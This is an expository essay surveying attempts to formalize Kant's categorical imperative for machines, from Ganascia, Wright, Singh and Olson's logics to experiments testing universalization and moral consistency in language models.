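It is also doubtful that judging maxims together is still Kant's test. The universal-law formula tests a maxim only against its own universal form, not against the agent's other maxims. The gang's code is coherent, but stealing in order to have secure possession of something fails on Korsgaard's practical reading, because if everyone did this, somebody would steal it back. So coherence can't replace universalization, though it could be a second stage for maxims that have passed on their own. The *Groundwork* offers some support for a second stage, since Kant writes there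 that all maxims should harmonize into a possible "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings under common laws. This belongs to a different formulation of the categorical imperative, although he thought the formulations were equivalent.

Kant also denied that real duties can conflict. On his view, only their grounds can, so Ruth has a reason to go and a reason to help but not two opposed duties. If he is right, at least one maxim in any inconsistent set must be misstated. In Ruth's set it is probably the fourth, which should have been "I answer a friend's questions unless the answer is somebody else's secret". This repair is better than either of the deletions, and it's what most people would do, but it requires somebody to think of the exception.

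### Ganascia's program for lying

In 2007, the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote an answer set program for a case that Kant had debated with the writer Benjamin Constant. A murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Constant held that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied that the duty to be truthful in declarations has no exceptions.

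Wright reproduces the part of the code that represents Kant's view. It starts with one of my maxims, such as answering questions with a lie, and assigns it to everyone else unless the program can prove that they have a different one. Another rule removes trust from anyone whose maxim is to lie. So every answer set with a maxim of lying also contains a loss of trust, which Ganascia apparently treats as decisive against lying.

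Wright objects that this makes Kant a consequentialist, and that the answer sets "merely reflect normative choices" that Ganascia made when he wrote the code. Universalization also has no effect on the result. The program removes trust from each liar separately, so it would rule out lying even for a single liar in a world of honest people, where Kant's liar does well. The default is also oddly placed, because it allows exceptions to who shares the maxim, although Kant's universal law is supposed to cover everyone, but not to the link between lying and distrust, where Powers needed them.

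The same paper has a program for Constant's view, and Ganascia prefers the result. The program's rule is to tell the truth unless the hearer does not deserve it, and a hearer does not deserve it if the truth would lead to something worse than a lie. Every answer set then requires lying to the murderer. As Wright grants, this is a much more natural use of defaults, but Ganascia had to write the exception himself.

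### Wright's argument for exposing conflicts

Wright's own approach, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, starts from Kant's philosophy of law. Kant wrote that a collision of duties "is not even conceivable". Wright points out that this looks false as a description of actual law. For example, one statute could require drivers to stop at stop signs and another could forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two would conflict if a local agency put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's remark as a demand on lawmakers. Conflicts will occur, and a public authority has to remove them because nobody can justly enforce two opposite obligations.

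Wright makes the same complaint about logics that tolerate conflict. Suppose the law requires punishing killers and forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. Some deontic logics accept both obligations and only block further conclusions, such as that the killer should go to prison. This avoids the explosion but leaves the court with two opposite obligations and no ruling. Wright wants a program that displays the possible resolutions and requires a choice.

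How the programmer words the exceptions makes a surprising difference:

| Rules | Result for a minor who has killed |
| --- | --- |
| Punish killers unless they are minors; do not punish minors unless they are killers | One answer set, with no verdict |
| Punish killers unless there is proof that they should not be punished; do not punish minors unless there is proof that they should | Two answer sets, one for each verdict |

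In the top row each rule cancels the other. Wright uses the pattern in the bottom row, adds labels that record which rule is overridden, and discards any answer set without a ruling. In another example, a person is attacked, tries to retreat, and then shoots the attacker. The program produces one answer set that forbids the shooting as murder and another that permits it as self-defence, and each shows which rule needs an exception. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so the programmer writes a self-defence exception into the murder rule, and only the answer set that permits the shooting remains. The murder rule keeps a general escape clause, so a new conflict, such as one over insanity, will again produce alternative answer sets.

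Wright also applies the method to lying, and reads Kant's reply to Constant as concerning a legal duty not to lie in official declarations, such as testimony under oath. The program has three rules: telling the truth in testimony is obligatory, lying to prevent harm is permissible, and lying to prevent harm is obligatory. Of the eight combinations of exceptions, three survive, one for each rule. If the programmer makes the rule about testimony strict, as Wright thinks Kant would have, truthfulness takes priority without any further decision.

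All this is more useful than a program that picks an extension without reporting the choice, because people can see what they are deciding. Wright also sees an advantage in belief revision here, because it makes each change to the rules explicit, while conflicting defaults can stay in the rule book indefinitely if a priority order decides which one applies. But Wright gets a definite answer partly by moving from ethics to law. On Kant's account, legal duties concern outward conduct, whatever the agent's maxim, so Wright's program doesn't test maxims. Its rankings and exceptions come from a legislature or a court, and private morality has no such institution.

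Ruth also can't wait for a court while the cyclist is bleeding. Wright suggests that a separate ethical system might play a role when a machine meets a conflict the law has not resolved. Powers was trying to design such a system.

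## Later logics and programs for the universal-law test

Twelve years after Powers's paper, Felix Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen wrote in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that formalizing the first formulation "in effect remains an open problem". Moshe Kroy had published a partial formalization in 1976. According to Singh, its central idea is that whatever is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This rules out making an exception of oneself but allows a world in which everyone may steal. Olson regards Kroy's principle as a version of the Golden Rule, which concerns what you want others to do to you rather than whether your plan is consistent.

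Lindner and Bentzen formalized the second formulation instead, which forbids treating people merely as means. In their software, HERA, the programmer lists an act's consequences, its goals, and whom each of these helps or harms. The act is permissible if everyone it uses as a means benefits from at least one of its goals and is harmed by none. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy. HERA classifies the gift as impermissible, although it makes both women happier, because Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. The false promise is impermissible because Bob's goal of keeping the money harms the lender. That harm plays no part in the universal-law test, and in HERA the programmer has to enter it.

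### Singh's program

Singh's program does test the first formulation. It runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover, which is software that searches for proofs in a logic the user has defined and checks every step. The underlying deontic logic makes obligations depend on context, so that O{A|B} means "A is obligatory in context B". Singh added the universal-law test as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code, using these definitions:

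- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
- A person wills the maxim if that person does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.

The axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable. Since "everyone" includes the agent, a universal maxim is effective as long as its goal comes about. This is Korsgaard's practical reading without the requirement that the act bring about the goal. For example, a maxim of lying to get easy money passes if there is one possible world in which everyone lies and the liar wins the lottery, unless the programmer adds a fact that rules this out.

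"Well-formed" means that the circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal, as they do in "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". By running the test on a computer, Singh discovered that the axiom is inconsistent without this condition, which the philosophical literature doesn't discuss.

The program's best result is that it distinguishes lies from jokes, which it can do only because it judges acts together with their purposes. Critics of Kant have complained that his ban on lying also covers jokes, and Korsgaard replied that a joke can succeed without deceiving anybody. Singh defines a lie as a maxim of knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that requires somebody to believe it. A joke involves the same act, but its goal doesn't require belief. The only other substantial premise, the "convention of trust", is that if everyone utters a given falsehood,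 nobody believes it. The goal of a lie therefore fails when the lie is universal, so Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited. It also proves that joking is permissible.

The proof can go straight from "everyone in need lies" to "everyone lies" because circumstances in Singh's formal language are true or false of a whole world, not of one person. When "I am strapped for cash" holds, everyone who wills the maxim lies. The theorem also covers lies in any circumstances, so it would rule out John Doe's maxim despite its narrow wording, but it makes no exception for emergencies.

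This causes trouble with the murderer at the door. Korsgaard argues that a murderer who hides his intentions thinks you don't know them. Even if everyone lied to such murderers, he would expect an honest answer, so the lie would still work. Singh gives the program three assumptions from this argument, and Isabelle proves that lying to him is permissible. But Singh notes in a code comment that the proof doesn't use these assumptions, so the program reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without following her argument. Singh also leaves out the convention of trust. With that premise, the earlier theorem would seem to forbid this lie too, since protecting the victim requires the murderer to believe it.

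Singh compared the program with two others, the base logic with no Kantian axiom and Kroy's formalization, which Singh also implemented in Isabelle. There were eight tests:

| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The formalization adds something to the base logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations apply to everyone alike | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
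| A duty to do A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | No | No | Yes |
| Acts that not everyone can do at once are prohibited | No | No | Yes |
| The logic represents maxims, not only acts | No | No | Yes |
| The logic can prohibit conventional acts, such as false promising | No | No | Yes |
| The logic can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | No | No | Yes |

The score of eight to two to nothing is less impressive than it looks, because Singh wrote the tests and checked the program against them during development. The base logic fails the first test by definition, and Singh shows that passing the fourth guarantees passing the third. None of the eight tests checks that harmless maxims pass, which is half of what a moral test has to get right. Still, the results show that the program has the properties Singh wanted and Kroy's lacks most of them.

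Singh believes that the choice of logic also answers Powers's call for nonmonotonic reasoning, because an obligation can lapse when the context changes. This helps with duties, such as Ruth's duty to meet her friend, which can lapse once she finds the cyclist, but not with facts about trust, since the convention of trust still begins with "if everyone".

### Olson's logic

Olson's logic, from April 2026, supplies the missing link between the act and the goal. It has operators for willing something, for causing something, and for acting *for* a purpose, and a maxim has the form "I will do this for that". These rules connect them:

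- Whoever acts for a purpose does the act and wills the purpose.
- Whoever acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of it.
- Whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it.
- Nobody wills both a statement and its opposite.

In Olson's example, Karli makes a false promise to her friend Jan to get money to travel. Olson's logic universalizes her maxim by replacing the names with variables. The variables for Karli and anything named in her purpose take "every", while the variable for Jan, who appears only in the act, takes "some". The result is "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody". If Jan's variable also took "every", the law would have each of these people making a false promise to everyone.

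The proof uses three facts. Someone besides Karli wants travel money (B1). A promise gets you the money only if the other person believes it (B2). People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3). It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, she therefore wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises.
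3. By B2, she wills a world in which promising gets nobody any money.
4. In particular, she wills that her own false promise to Jan does not get her the money.
5. But she also wills her maxim, so she wills that her false promise *does* get her the money.
6. Nobody can will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The derivation uses the universal law only in step 1, to establish that someone makes a false promise. Karli's own plan already contains one, since by the first rule, acting on her maxim includes making the false promise to Jan. We can start from that promise, apply B3 and B2 as before, and reach the same contradiction without universalizing anything.

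The problem comes from B3, which lets a single liar destroy all trust. If we add the fact that somebody has made a false promise, then nobody believes promises, and an honest promise doesn't get Karli the money either. Stranger still, the logic then forbids her to borrow from Jan even if she means to repay.

Singh's premise avoids this, because trust collapses only when everyone lies, but it implies nothing about a world in which nearly everyone lies. The quantifier "most", which Olson hopes to add, would be better than either. One liar would then be harmless, and the other liars would have to come from the universal law. B1 would also need to be stronger, since one more person who wants travel money would no longer be enough.

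In Olson's version of Korsgaard's example, Karli kills a rival for a job, and her plan conflicts with her goal only when it is universalized. She can hold the job securely only if nobody murders her, and her own plan doesn't include her murder. But if everyone follows the same plan and somebody else wants the job, that person will set out to murder her.

The third example is "I will not help others, in order to have time for leisure". If everyone did this, nobody would help Karli. Olson assumes that every living person needs some help, so Karli would be dead, and nobody can will anything without being alive. Olson's logic classifies this as a contradiction in the will, which gives a duty with some latitude, and the false promise as a contradiction in conception, which gives a strict duty. It then derives an obligation for Karli to help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*, because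 the definition of obligation reverses the act but leaves the purpose unchanged.

A maxim is permissible in Olson's logic if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law. New facts can create a contradiction and so cancel a permission, which makes the logic nonmonotonic in the sense Powers wanted. It also has the computational difficulty of default reasoning, since a permission depends on there being no contradiction. Olson's three formal proofs all concern wrong acts. Olson gives a prose argument for a permissible case, in which a surgeon cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life.

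Both authors assume that the maxim is already correctly worded. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that a maxim worded this way might pass. Singh imagines a military drone whose software has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. An "input parser" must first turn the situation into a maxim that mentions the hospital, and Singh leaves this parser to future work.

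### Letting observation settle the facts

All these proofs rely on facts that the author typed in. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose using logic to work out what would have to be true for an act to be ethical, and empirical methods, such as surveys and machine learning, to find out whether it is true.

Their generalization principle applies to an "action plan", which consists of an agent's reasons C and an act A. The plan passes only if

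◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that", and the arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the act. In words, the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still held and the agent still acted.

Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install better security and I could no longer get away with it, so one of my reasons would be false. Whether shops would do this is an empirical question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. Or suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it shortens the trip, emergency or not. Applying the principle means asking whether sirens would still work if every ambulance driver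 did this, and a study of drivers could provide the answer.

This is the best answer so far to where Powers's buttressing facts should come from. A programmer can't add the silly rule about walking to work in the sun if somebody has to check it. The weakness is that the facts concern a world nobody has observed, so shop owners can only predict what they would do, and people often predict their own behavior badly.

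In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) doubts that machines could judge what it is rational to believe, or could imagine a world where everybody acts on the same plan. This objection is much weaker now, since any current language model can describe what shops would do if everyone shoplifted. McDonald's objections to Kim and colleagues' principle have held up better. The principle checks only whether a universal practice is possible, so a plan to ignore people in need passes. It leaves out Kant's second test, of what one can will, which Olson tries to formalize in a proof about leisure.

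McDonald also draws on Powers's point that Kant supplements the test with other principles. Kant's argument against suicide, for instance, assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Kim and colleagues provide no such principles, and it is hard to see how a survey could establish the one about self-love.

Kim and colleagues add two more requirements, that an act maximize utility and that it respect other people's autonomy. McDonald gives a case that meets all three. Everyone owns a self-driving car and has agreed that the car may swerve into pedestrians if a crash is unavoidable and there are fewer pedestrians than passengers. McDonald thinks this is still wrong because it uses the pedestrians merely as a means. That conclusion isn't obvious if the policy makes everyone safer, including pedestrians, and everyone actually agreed to it. McDonald would put more weight on Kant's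 second formulation, but admits that a machine would then need to recognize persons and tell when someone is using them merely as a means.

### Universalization in language models

The companies that train today's language models don't rely on a logical test. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, guides their training with principles explained in prose. It takes experiments to find out whether a model trained this way considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

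Piatti and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), and Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of it. Five copies of a model share a lake and decide each month how much fish to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left the stock collapses. In one condition, the experimenters add a sentence to the prompt about what happens if everyone takes more than a certain amount. Curvo and colleagues ran each condition three times and counted how many of the 12 months the fish lasted:

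| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |

These effects are large, but the added sentence goes beyond the question "what if everybody did that?" by including the sustainable limit as a number and the fact that the stock will shrink if everyone exceeds it. In Powers's terms, the experimenters supplied the buttressing fact and did the universalizing themselves, so the models only had to act on the answer. A useful control would state the limit without mentioning everyone.

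Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained universalization into a model, using a formula from economics:

value of an act = (1 − κ) × (my expected payoff, given what others will probably do) + κ × (my payoff if the other player does as I do)

In a simplified example, two players choose at the same time. Each gets 65 if both cooperate and 25 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. If I expect 30% of people to cooperate, cooperating is worth 26.5 to me and defecting 44.5, so a selfish player (κ = 0) defects. If the other player does as I do, cooperating is worth 65 and defecting 25. With κ = 0.5, the totals are 45.75 for cooperating and 34.75 for defecting, so I cooperate.

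Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions with κ = 0.5, using a version of the game in which one player moves first. They then estimated κ from the model's choices in this and two other games. It had risen from 0.05 to 0.41. The measure is rough, because κ also rose, to 0.17, in a copy trained to be purely selfish. Describing Kantian preferences in the prompt, without training, made the model cooperate often, but its choices didn't follow the payoffs as the formula requires.

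The formula also departs from Kant. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while betraying a cooperative partner gives the betrayer 90 and the partner 10. If everyone cooperates when moving first and betrays when moving second, each player gets 90 half the time and 10 the other half. The average of 50 is higher than 45, so the formula recommends betrayal. The trained model learned this well, reciprocating cooperation in only 32% of runs of this version but in all runs of the other five. A rule that recommends betraying people who trust you whenever universal betrayal yields a high enough payoff is closer to utilitarian calculation than to a test for contradiction.

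Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, studied consistency without universalization, which bears on Powers's idea of judging maxims together. They asked three small models moral questions from the standpoint of one ethical theory at a time, including deontology, and posed each dilemma in three slightly different ways. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which includes deontic logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between pairs of answers. The contradiction rate varied by theory and dilemma, reaching as high as 78%. Larger models may well do better, and some of the contradictions could come from the translation or from real differences between the three questions. Anyone using a language model as Singh's input parser would have to separate these sources of error before trusting the verdicts.
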